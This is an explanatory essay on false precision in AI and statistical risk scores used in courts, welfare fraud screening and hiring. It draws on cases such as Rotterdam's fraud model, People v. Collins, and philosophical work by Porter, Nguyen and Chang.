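# False precision: how AI scores can hide contested value judgments in courts, welfare and hiring

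## How AI scores enter decisions, and the argument that they hide values

A score is a number that a model assigns to a person or case, such as a probability of rearrest, a risk level from 1 to 20 or a suitability mark out of 100. Judges consult scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, welfare agencies use them to choose which claims to check, and employers sort applicants by them. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) traces the practice back to a 1928 model of parole violation, and many later tools are short lists of points that a clerk can add up by hand.

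Scoring is now much more widespread. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that more than 60% of people in the United States lived where courts used a risk assessment tool. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* found that one French welfare model scores nearly half the country's population each year. Researchers have also begun to test general-purpose language models as a source of such scores.

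Critics object that AI scores make choices about values look like measurements. To judge that objection, readers need to know something about how a score is produced. In an invented example, an official at a benefits office opens a claimant's file and sees "fraud risk 0.37".

### From past records to a number

The office cares whether claims are honest, but no database records honesty directly. Whoever builds the model has to pick a recorded outcome, called the target variable, to stand in for it.

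The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model of this sort from 2017 to 2021. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the model, its code and its training data for the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, as they describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The training data covered people the city had already investigated. Each person had a label, "fraud" or "no fraud", and 315 other pieces of information, including age, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. An algorithm searched these records for patterns that separated the two labels and produced 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted a person using the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether the person was female, and each new tree corrected for the earlier trees' mistakes. For a new claimant, the software ran the same 315 inputs through all the trees, added up the results and scaled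 the total to a number between 0 and 1.

Officials then ranked the city's welfare recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. The city investigated about 1,000 people in an average year. Some had to hand over bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted the toothbrushes. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. The city's own evaluation had found it only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection.

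Liu and colleagues put the same chain into notation. Let X be the recorded facts about a person and Y the target, which equals 1 if the outcome occurs. The model estimates the risk

R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the probability of the outcome among people whose recorded facts are x. The institution chooses a threshold t and acts when the estimate exceeds t. A budget may fix the threshold (there are only so many investigators), or a view about which errors cost more.

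On this account, a score of 0.37 means that investigators recorded "fraud" in about 37 of every 100 past cases with records like this claimant's, provided the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Braun and colleagues note that Rotterdam's training data did not represent its wider welfare population and tended to produce higher scores. A figure that is accurate for people the city once had reason to investigate may therefore be too high for everyone else.

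The prediction target can also differ from what the institution cares about. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for eight prominent tools, three of which come from courts, welfare and hiring.

| Tool | What the institution wants to know | What the model predicts | What someone then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, a US court tool | Pretrial risk | Rearrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant, or what bail to set |
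| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used by a US county | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue, a hiring platform | Job performance | Success in the job after joining | Whether to hire or interview someone |

### Predicting and deciding

The table lists predictions and decisions separately in its last two columns. A defendant's likelihood of rearrest is a prediction, which later events can bear out or not. The decision whether to detain the defendant also involves the defendant's liberty, the presumption of innocence and the safety of other people. Liu and colleagues point out that a judge in a US pretrial hearing can release the defendant without conditions, release them under supervision, set money bail or order detention. The probability of rearrest is not enough to determine which of these the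 judge should choose.

Part of the gap between a score and a decision is factual. Most risk scores estimate what will happen if nobody intervenes, and *Triage Score* (2026) objects that they therefore cannot separate people whom an intervention would help from people for whom it would change nothing. Suppose one defendant has a 50% chance of rearrest, which supervision would cut to 48%, and another has a 30% chance, which supervision would cut to 15%. Supervising 100 people like the first defendant, who has the higher score, would prevent two rearrests, while supervising 100 like the second would prevent fifteen. The usual score estimates E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention, but the effect of intervening is the difference between that and E[Y(1) | X], the expected outcome with it. A model can predict the outcome without intervention accurately and contain no information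 about this effect. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) makes the related complaint that none of the standard measures of a model's quality captures what happens once somebody acts on a prediction.

Estimating the effect of help still would not settle who should get it first. Homelessness services in the United States commonly give priority to the households at greatest risk, whereas medical triage often favours the patients who would gain most from treatment. These are rival principles about who has the stronger claim, and an agency with perfect estimates of both risk and benefit would still have to choose between them or combine them.

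Once a threshold is set, it is easy to confuse a prediction with a decision, and official statements about "human decisions" do not always distinguish the two. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, it should review, and says that staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a spokesperson saying of the department's existing model for benefit advances, "Real people always make the final call". A month before the news of the trial, the department told Parliament that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). These statements can all be true, but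 choosing whose claim to review is also a decision, and it burdens the claimant even if the official finds nothing wrong.

### When a language model supplies the number

Suppose the benefits office has no statistical model, and a caseworker pastes the claimant's file into a chatbot and asks for a fraud risk from 0 to 100. The chatbot replies 37. This looks like a statistical model's score of 0.37, but it comes from a different process. Nobody has chosen a target variable or fitted a model to the office's records. The chatbot produces "37" as a likely continuation of the text, based on what it learned in training about fraud, claimants and ratings. Unless the caseworker specifies what to predict, over what period and whose finding would settle it, nobody can check the figure against outcomes.

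When the question has a checkable answer, language models' scores are informative. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on outcomes from US census data and found that their scores were strongly predictive but poorly calibrated. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 316 tasks across 31 datasets. On a typical task, the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked a person with the outcome above a person without it about 72% of the time, but its probabilities were off by about 24 percentage points. On many tasks the probabilities were consistently too high or too low, so a model could rank people sensibly and still give them the wrong probabilities. These models are now old and newer ones may well do better, but the office would need labelled outcomes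 of its own to find out.

Ratings that aren't tied to a defined outcome are less stable. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade the same answers under the same criteria, changing only the number scale. Compared with a 0–5 scale, 14.2% of the scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100. Rounding cannot explain this, because the nearest whole number on a 0–5 scale is never more than 10 points away. Scores were more sensitive to the scale on tasks that call for judgment than on tasks with a verifiable answer (19.9% against 11.8%), and less sensitive with stronger models. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports that scores on subjective tasks shift with the scale.

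Those experiments graded pieces of text, whereas *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used the records of real households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. Language models compared the households in pairs to build a priority list. The lists differed from run to run, from model to model and from the official scoring systems. A follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), counted loops in which a model puts household A before B, B before C, and C before A. Any ranking has to break such a loop somewhere, so a household's place in the queue can depend on how the software happens to break it.

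The question of values therefore arises in different places for the two kinds of score. People can at least identify a statistical model's target and threshold and ask who chose them. When a language model gives only a rating, the model itself weighs need against suspicion, or one hardship against another, without instructions from anyone at the office on how to do so.

### What "fraud risk 0.37" settles and what it leaves open

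Take the more favourable case, a calibrated statistical model. From 0.37 the office learns how often investigators recorded fraud in similar past cases. It also learns that this claimant ranks above someone at 0.20 and below someone at 0.60. Several matters of fact remain open:

- Whether this claimant has committed fraud. The number describes a group of similar records.
- Whether any wrong payment comes from deceit or from a mistake, and in whose favour. A claim at risk of being incorrect may mean that the claimant gets too much, gets too little or is committing fraud, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains to people under review.
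- Whether an investigation would recover or prevent anything.

More evidence could in principle answer all of these. It could not answer the following:

- Whether 0.37 is high enough to act on. If the office investigates 100 people with this score, it should expect about 37 findings of fraud and 63 people investigated without one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each result is.
- How much a home visit, or a suspended payment, should count against the money saved.
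- Whether the office may hold a claimant's poor Dutch or family circumstances against her, even if they do predict the label.
- Whether the office ought to look as hard for people it underpays as for people it overpays.

A caseworker takes some position on these matters whatever they do with the file, even if they leave it closed.

### The laundering argument

Critics call it laundering when a value judgment comes out of a technical process looking like a technical finding, whether or not anyone intends it. Assembled from several writers, the argument has four premises:

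1. Scores contain contested value judgments, on which informed and reasonable people disagree.
2. Their numerical form makes scores look more exact and more factual than they are.
3. People and institutions therefore stop weighing those judgments.
4. Accountable people should make those judgments openly.

Each of these can be false while the other three are true, and each needs its own kind of support.

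The claim that scores contain value judgments is about how people build them. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) lists the choices and assumptions, often unspoken, behind decisions based on predictions. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains that people who write rules by hand can weigh need, merit and other concerns separately, while people who train a model have to combine them all in the target it predicts. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) describes similar choices in regulation. When regulators try to quantify risks to rights such as privacy or equal treatment, someone must select one conception of the right, a metric for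 it and a level of risk to tolerate. In the benefits office, predicting "fraud" rather than "wrong payment in either direction" already ranks one concern above another. The premise that scores contain contested value judgments would fail for any score whose built-in choices nobody seriously disputes.

A score can contain a value judgment without hiding it, though. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan themselves accept that setting an explicit target may bring value choices into the open. They cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on US housing assistance, where authorities ranked veterans above households especially burdened by rent and rarely gave reasons. To train a model, they would have had to agree on what the assistance was for.

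The premise about numerical form concerns the people who read scores, so inspecting the model cannot establish it. The textbook chapter warns of a "veneer of objective assessment" when software copies subjective human judgments, as with programs that learn to grade essays from teachers' marks. A score of 0.37 could plausibly have the same effect, because its two decimal places make it look more precise than a colleague's "I'd have a look at this one". But a caseworker who has seen many such scores lead to no findings may treat it as a rough hint.

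Whether decision-makers stop weighing values when they are given a score is a separate question, which experiments and case records have to answer. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) describes the dispute over COMPAS as one in which a judge receives a score without seeing the hypotheses and assumptions behind it, or the relevant criticisms of them. That is a reason to worry about what judges overlook, but it is not evidence that any judge has overlooked it. A caseworker might mistake a score of 0.37 for an exact measurement and still ask whether a home visit is proportionate. The score would then mislead her about the facts without replacing her value judgment.

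The last premise is a moral and political claim, so no experiment could prove it. Liu and colleagues argue that institutions should make their unstated social objectives explicit and open to deliberation. Orwat and colleagues worry that choices about rights lack democratic legitimacy when scattered actors make them without political debate. Someone could accept the other premises and reject this one, arguing that individual officials who weigh values openly treat like cases differently, or that some trade-offs go better when nobody has to defend them in public. Someone could also accept the premise and deny that the benefits office is at fault. If the city council had debated the target and the cut-off, published both and answered for them at the next election, accountable people would already have made the judgment openly, and the caseworker who acts on a score of 0.37 would be carrying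 it out.

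## Why institutions turn judgments into numbers

Following a published cut-off protects a caseworker in a way that using her own judgment does not. If a claimant accuses her of picking on him, she can answer that everyone above the cut-off gets a visit. This kind of protection is central to the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), which argues that numbers appeal most to officials whose authority is weak, such as unelected bureaucrats, because a decision made by the numbers at least looks fair and impersonal.

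### Officials under suspicion

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built flood defences and waterways, is the main example in Porter (1996), *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so they rarely checked its calculations closely. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction began. Spending grew, and so did opposition from electricity companies, which disliked public dams, and railways, which disliked public canals. Both sent people to the hearings, where they made the Corps explain how it sampled freight traffic and what interest rates it assumed. They won few of these disputes, but the Corps found it much harder to defend its discretion and had to spell out its methods.

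Rival agencies caused the Corps worse trouble. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, wanted to dam the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice of agency depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation or through flood control. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open dispute lasted more than a decade. To avoid a repeat, the government moved towards uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them. Such experts gain authority because they are supposedly only following rules, and Porter describes this authority as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence".

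Porter calls this ideal mechanical objectivity. A result is objective in this sense when it comes from following explicit rules that leave as little room as possible for personal judgment. He distinguishes this from truth, and company accounts illustrate the difference. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that standard figures often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's professional opinion. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standardisation, and the accountants largely lost the argument. Porter notes that perfectly legal accounts can still be thoroughly misleading. Similarly, Rotterdam's fraud model would have given a claimant the same score whichever official ran it, but its unrepresentative training data tended to push that score too high.

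This history does not prove that any particular court or welfare agency adopted AI scores out of weakness. An office with many more claims than investigators has a reason to sort the claims even if everybody trusts it, and Porter grants that accountants would use numbers even without pressure from distrust. *In Numbers We Trust*, by Jerome Ravetz in Issues in Science and Technology, draws a contrast from Porter's book that does fit Porter's account. High-energy physicists, whose standing is secure, rely heavily on a detailed personal sense of which colleagues to trust.

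An official whose protection depends on other people believing that she had no choice also has a motive for laundering, because numbers can hide the choices she made. Porter observes that accountants still make many judgments behind an appearance of routine computation.

### What people must agree on before they can count

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the term commensuration for what all these calculations do, which is compare different things on a common metric, such as a price or a mark out of 100. Suppose a homelessness agency gives a household points for each month on the street and more points for a chronic illness. The score turns differences in kind between households into differences in amount, so a household with nine points goes ahead of one with eight. Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as a form of power. In this example, whoever sets the points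 decides how many months on the street equal an illness. Anyone who objects to trading off the two at all has to challenge the whole system, because changing the points would not meet the objection.

Alain Desrosières, a French statistician and historian of statistics, studied an earlier step: before anyone can count, people have to agree on which cases are alike. A government that wants to count the unemployed must first decide whether to include someone who works a few hours a week, or someone who has given up looking. Then its clerks can count consistently, and the result is solid enough for ministers and unions to base arguments on. People make such categories by agreement, but Desrosières did not conclude that they are fictions, because they have real effects when institutions act on them.

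The label "fraud" in a welfare model rests on an agreement about which cases count as alike, for example whether an honest mistake counts as fraud. An agency that buys a finished model adopts this agreement without having debated it. When a caseworker asks a chatbot for a fraud risk and gets 37, there may have been no such agreement.

### When the metric takes over

An institution that uses a convenient measure can lose sight of what the measure was for. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this problem value capture, which *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) defines by three conditions. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or quantified one. Third, that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in the area.

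Nguyen's main case is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which Espeland studied with Michael Sauder. Before the ranking existed, law schools had different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor communities nearby, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Espeland and Sauder read applicants' online discussions and found that most came to treat the "best" school as the highest-ranked one. Nguyen sees the schools' administrators somewhat differently. A dean who chases the ranking because donations fall when the school slips may still hold her own values, whereas an applicant who no longer asks what she wants from law school is using the ranking in place of her own judgment.

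This can happen without financial pressure and despite warnings. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report alongside the ranking and said plainly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and cared a great deal about their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

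An institution can use a metric without value capture. A benefits office might count the frauds it finds each month, check once a year whether claimants are getting the right money, and change the count if it proved a poor guide. Nguyen regards this as the controlled use of a proxy. He contrasts it with "application capture", in which people still describe their values as before but apply them through the metric. Under application capture, staff would still say their job is to pay people correctly, but they would judge each month by the number of frauds found. This would be hard to spot from outside because the office's stated aims would not have changed.

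Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong. Clear targets motivate people and make it easy to justify oneself to others. He mainly objects that a metric has to stay stable and countable across a large institution, so people who adopt it unaltered give up fitting their values to their own circumstances. His evidence mostly concerns people and governments pursuing a rank, whereas a judge reads a score about somebody else.

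### Candidates whom no score can rank

If an institution gives every option a numerical score and treats a higher score as better, it ranks every pair of options as better, worse or equal, even if it uses the scores only as rough guides. This is because any two real numbers are either equal or one is greater than the other. The ranking does little harm when the score is an estimated probability of rearrest, since one estimate can only be higher than another, lower or the same. It matters more when the score is supposed to express suitability for a job or the strength of a claim to help.

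In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the underlying assumption the Trichotomy Thesis: if two things are comparable in value, one is better or they are equally good. She thinks this is false. Her small-improvement argument, set out step by step in *Hard Choices* (2017), uses desserts, but it works the same way for job candidates.

Suppose the benefits office is hiring a caseworker. Amira has ten years' experience in welfare law. Ben speaks four languages that claimants use and is very good with people in distress. The panel has studied both files and asks who is more suitable.

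1. The panel judges that Amira is neither more nor less suitable than Ben.
2. It then imagines Amira with one addition, a short course in housing law. This improved candidate, Amira+, is more suitable than Amira.
3. Amira+ is still not more suitable than Ben. A short course is too small a thing to decide between such different strengths.
4. If Amira and Ben were equally suitable, anyone more suitable than Amira would also be more suitable than Ben. Amira+ is more suitable than Amira and not more suitable than Ben, so Amira and Ben are not equally suitable.
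5. Amira is therefore not better than Ben, not worse and not equally good.

No set of scores can match these judgments, however many decimal places it uses. Under step 1, the panel must give Amira and Ben the same score, say 72. Under step 2, Amira+ must score above 72, which puts her above Ben and contradicts step 3.

Ranges do not solve the problem either. The panel could give each candidate a range and call one better only if her whole range lies above the other's. Ranges of 70–71 for Amira, 72–73 for Amira+ and 60–80 for Ben fit all three judgments. But the panel should also be able to judge that Ben+, a slightly improved Ben, is better than Ben and still not better than Amira. If the top of Amira's range is at least as high as the top of Ben's, then Amira+, whose range lies wholly above Amira's, also lies wholly above Ben. If Ben's top is higher, Ben+ lies wholly above Amira. Either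 way, the ranges rank a pair that the panel declined to rank. Separate marks for legal knowledge and for languages avoid the contradiction, as long as nobody adds them up.

On Chang's view, Amira and Ben can still be compared. She distinguishes incommensurable values, which no common unit can measure, from incomparable options, between which no relation of comparison holds. For example, no unit measures what an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, yet the achievement plainly adds more.

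Chang's argument that candidates like Amira and Ben are comparable would start with someone who has Amira's kind of experience but hardly any of it. That person is clearly less suitable than Ben. If her experience improved a little at a time, she would eventually match Amira. It is hard to believe that one small improvement could make her incomparable with Ben, so Amira and Ben should be comparable too. Chang concludes that a fourth relation can hold between options, which she calls being "on a par". She acknowledges that reasoning by small steps looks like the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and she argues separately that her reasoning does not depend on vagueness.

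### Is it only ignorance or vagueness?

Ben may in fact be the better candidate, and the panel may just not know enough to tell. If so, step 1 reflects only the panel's uncertainty, and the argument fails. Chang answers that ignorance seems impossible in some cases, such as which of two desserts tastes better to you right now. You might find neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastier than the other. Adding cream might make the pie tastier, but still not tastier than the sorbet. This is persuasive for desserts because you are the authority on your own taste. A hiring panel has no such authority over who would make the better caseworker, so Chang has to extend the point beyond taste. She adds that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better. A sceptic could accept the dessert case and still think the panel doesn't know enough.

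John Broome offers a different explanation in a volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz. He compares "better" with "redder". In a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple, some are neither definitely redder than a reddish orange nor definitely not redder. Broome explains these cases by the vagueness of "redder" alone. On the theory he uses, a vague word can acceptably be made precise in many ways, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. For "more suitable", each way might be an exact weighting of legal knowledge against languages. Amira ranks higher on some weightings and Ben on others, and a short course in housing law changes the result on only a few.

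Chang replies that this would make the choice too easy, because if the problem were only a vague word, the panel could make its meaning more precise however it liked, or flip a coin. In *Human in the Loop!* she argues that the fact that two options are on a par never makes it permissible to flip a coin between them. Readers who think a coin flip is an acceptable way to choose between Amira and Ben will not find this convincing.

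The laundering argument holds even if Chang is wrong. Suppose a hiring tool, using weights its designers picked, gives Ben 74 and Amira 72. If Broome is right, the two-point gap comes from choosing one acceptable weighting among many. If there is a correct ranking that the panel merely doesn't know, the designers' choice of weights is no evidence of what it is. If Chang is right, neither candidate is better and they are not equal, so any single score misdescribes them. An employer could avoid these problems by defining "suitable" as a recorded outcome, such as staying two years in the post, and ranking people by their predicted chance of it. That ranking would be factual, but the employer would first have to decide that staying two years is what matters.

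In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), the interviewer suggests that AI would go wrong only in the hard cases. This is a version of the objection that a forced ranking is harmless if either choice would be reasonable anyway. Chang replies by comparing AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The choices may be good ones, but a child who always follows them becomes the person the parents wanted.

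Widespread use of the same tool adds a more concrete harm in hiring. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project Chang leads on AI and hard choices, and uses differently qualified job candidates as an example of options on a par. A panel choosing once between Amira and Ben could reasonably pick either. If a hundred employers use the same tool with the same weights, people like Amira lose to people like Ben every time, though none of those employers has decided that legal experience matters less.

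### The case for numbers

Someone can accept all of this and still prefer scores to officials' unaided judgment. Porter imagines a tax system without detailed rules, in which experts tell each citizen what to pay. He allows that the experts might do a better job than the rules, but tax bills would vary sharply from place to place, and citizens would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power. The same worry applies to caseworkers. Two of them can read the same file and disagree, or one can decide differently on Monday and on Friday, and nobody may notice. A fixed statistical model gives identical files identical scores. Treating claimants in the same position alike makes administration tidier, and it is also a matter of fairness to those who face a home visit.

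Discretion can hide values at least as well as a score does. A caseworker who says "I'd have a look at this one" may have weighed the claimant's manner, the money at stake and the distress a visit would cause, in proportions she couldn't state. The American housing authorities that put veterans first mostly didn't explain why. Critics who want more judgment and fewer numbers have to say whose judgment they mean. Porter recalls that the French social researcher Frédéric Le Play wrote in 1885 that states with a hereditary aristocracy did not really need statistics. Le Play thought aristocrats had grown up to govern and could do so almost by instinct, but that arrangement was hardly better for most people.

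Numbers also give outsiders something definite to attack. The railways could question the Corps's interest rates without its goodwill. In American schools, Porter writes, standardised tests weakened teachers' autonomy and helped ease the suspicions of parents who thought their child deserved faster promotion. Journalists found the flaw in Rotterdam's model because they could obtain its data and code, whereas they could not have examined a caseworker's hunch that way. Some defenders go further and argue that building a model forces an institution to state its objectives.

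This argument strongly supports scores that outsiders can inspect. It is much weaker for a supplier's secret model, and weaker still for a chatbot's rating, because language models that ranked homeless households gave different lists from one run to the next. The Kings River dispute is also a warning, because both agencies had figures and ended up fighting mainly over how to measure the benefits.

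Consistency also doesn't settle which values a score should reflect. A model that counts weak Dutch language skills against claimants will do so uniformly. Even when a formula is published, officials may forget what it omits. This is close to the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's worry that considerations that are hard to quantify lose out to those that are easy to quantify.

Much of the benefit claimed for scoring comes from having a public rule, which need not involve a score. The hiring panel could announce that when candidates have such different strengths, it will prefer the one with more languages, or that it will draw lots. Outsiders could check either policy, and the panel would not have to pretend that Ben is two points better than Amira. If it chose languages, it would have to defend that preference to Amira.

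## What false precision is

A result is falsely precise when someone states it more exactly than the evidence, or the question itself, allows. When a hiring tool scores Ben at 74 and Amira at 72, the two-point gap is more exact than anything the panel knows or has decided, even if the tool added up its points correctly.

False precision is easy to confuse with several other faults. Suppose a benefits office has overpaid a claimant by exactly £1,000, and its officials must estimate the sum from incomplete payslips.

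- Inaccuracy is distance from the truth. An official who says "about £3,000" is badly inaccurate, but she has not claimed much precision.
- Bias, in the statistical sense, is error that leans one way. If her estimates for many claimants average £200 too high, they are biased, even if she rounds every one of them.
- Overconfidence is more certainty than a person's record justifies. An official who calls herself certain that claimants lied, and is wrong a third of the time, is overconfident without using a number.
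- Miscalibration is a mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If half the claims that an official rates at 30% turn out to be fraudulent, her probabilities are miscalibrated.
- False precision is exactness without support. An official who reports £1,012.46 on the strength of three blurred payslips is falsely precise, although she is only £12.46 from the truth.

Even a calibrated model can produce falsely precise scores. Suppose the office has 100 past cases like a new claimant's, and investigators recorded fraud in 37 of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 47%. The method used to calculate this range captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. With 10,000 such cases and the same proportion, the interval would run from about 36% to 38%. The second decimal place in "0.37" is meaningful only if the score is based on thousands of similar cases.

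This is false precision about facts, and more data would reduce it. False precision about values is an exact answer to a question that has no single answer until someone makes a value judgment. Suppose the homelessness agency with the points system gives one point for each month on the street and five for a chronic illness. A household with nine months and no illness scores nine, and a household with two months and an illness scores seven. If the agency gave eight points for an illness, the second household would score ten and go first. The agency could not determine which number to use by collecting more facts about the households.

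Once the agency has chosen five points, it is exact and correct to say that the two households score nine and seven under the agency's rule. This becomes false precision when someone leaves out "under the agency's rule" and presents the scores as a finding about which household has the stronger claim.

### One chance in 12 million

The Supreme Court of California's decision in *People v. Collins* (1968) describes a famous case of false precision about facts, from a robbery trial in Los Angeles. In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley and took her purse. She saw a young blonde woman running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins roughly fitted the description, but the witnesses' identifications of them were weak.

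To strengthen the case, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule. Under this rule, the probability that several independent things all occur is the product of their separate probabilities. The instructor could not say how common yellow cars were, so the prosecutor supplied that figure and five others himself. He assumed 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a blonde woman, 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car:

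1/10 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/12,000,000.

He told the jury that these were conservative estimates and that the real chance was something like one in a billion. The jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm appealed, and the court reversed his conviction.

The prosecutor multiplied correctly, but he had offered no evidence for any of the six figures, so the result was no more reliable than his guesses. If each feature were twice as common as he assumed, the answer would be 1 in 187,500. He had also not shown that the features were independent, and the court pointed out that most men with beards probably have moustaches too. If they all do, the moustache adds no information, and removing it changes the answer to 1 in 3 million.

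Even if the figure of 1 in 12 million had been well supported, it would have been the chance that a random couple matched the description. The prosecutor invited the jury to treat it as the chance that the Collinses were innocent. The court's appendix calculates the chance that another couple also matched, supposing that 12 million couples could have been near the scene. On average, one of them would match. There is about a 37% chance that none matches, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. The witnesses had seen a matching couple, so there was at least one. That leaves 26 chances in 63, or just over 40%, that at least one other couple fitted the description.

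The court saw no inherent conflict between law and mathematics, but it objected to this use of mathematics. It believed that the demonstration had unduly impressed the jurors. The court inferred this without testimony from them, but the case was close, and the jury took five ballots over about eight hours.

### Can a percentage be precise for one person?

Modern risk tools use records of real people, so they avoid the prosecutor's worst mistake, but they still apply a group's percentage to one member. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke, researchers in forensic mental health, argued that the margin of error for a single person is too wide for such tools to be useful.

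Hart and colleagues used the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories, as one example. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35%) later committed another violent act. Hart and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual in it. They concluded that margins like these made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

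Both ranges come from a standard formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If p is the observed proportion, n the number of people observed and z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Setting p = 0.35 and n = 116 gives the range for the group. Hart and colleagues got the range for an individual by setting n = 1.

In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, the statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015) replied that this step makes no sense. The formula applies to counts of observed people, and one person either reoffends or does not, so the count for that person must be 0 or 1, not 0.35. Whatever the value of n, the formula also still estimates the rate in the group.

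Hart and colleagues' own card-game example shows the error in their method. A player wins if the card dealt from a full, shuffled deck is not a diamond. The chance of winning is 75%, yet their method puts a range of 12% to 99% around it for a single deal. That range is wrong because the chance is known exactly, even though the player cannot know how the deal will turn out.

Imrey and Dawid distinguish two things that people call a person's risk. An individualized risk is the rate among people who share the person's recorded characteristics, and this is what the tools estimate. An individual risk would be the person's own underlying tendency, which might differ from that of everyone else in the category. Two populations can have the same 60% reoffending rate even if individual risks differ between them. In one, every offender has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of offenders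 are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. If two people are drawn at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, that only one does is 48% and that neither does is 16%. Records with one outcome per person therefore cannot distinguish these populations, however many people they cover. Doctors can estimate a patient's own risk of migraines or epileptic seizures by observing that patient many times, but courts cannot do this with violent crime.

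Imrey and Dawid are right about the calculation. The range of 3% to 91% has no valid interpretation, and a tool's estimates for groups become more precise with more records. But their argument also counts against the common habit of describing a group's rate as one person's risk. The records support the claim that "about 35% of people in his category committed another violent act" to within several percentage points, but they could never support the claim that "his own risk is 35%." Imrey and Dawid blame phrases like "her risk" for much of the confusion.

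Imrey and Dawid add that courts can benefit from these tools without knowing anyone's individual risk. If judges detain more people from high-risk groups and fewer from low-risk ones, there should be less violence and fewer needless detentions overall. They leave to social policy such questions as whether a court may detain a particular defendant because of what similar people did. They also accept that two tools may classify the same person differently, with no objective reason to prefer either.

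### Which group to count

Tools can disagree in this way because everyone belongs to many groups. The reference-class problem is the problem of deciding which group's rate to use as a person's probability. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts its definition from *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) and borrows a rodeo example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Of all the spectators at the rodeo, 99% got in without paying, compared with 10% of the former Boy Scouts and about 33% of the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he didn't pay could be 0.99, 0.10 or about 0.33, depending on the group used, and no records exist for people like him in both respects.

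Narrowing the group does not solve the problem. A group of people exactly like Alfred contains only Alfred, and defining a larger group means ignoring some differences between its members. Roth and Tolbert argue that training a statistical model amounts to finding such groups automatically, so a model has the same problem even though it gives each person a single number.

Some groups are still clearly worse guides than others. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at a Washington club where most attendants but few members were Black. A white woman handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, and ordered him to fetch her coat. She had used race as her reference class, but all the attendants wore uniforms, so looking at his clothes would have corrected her mistake. Alfred's case is harder because there is no similar clue to check.

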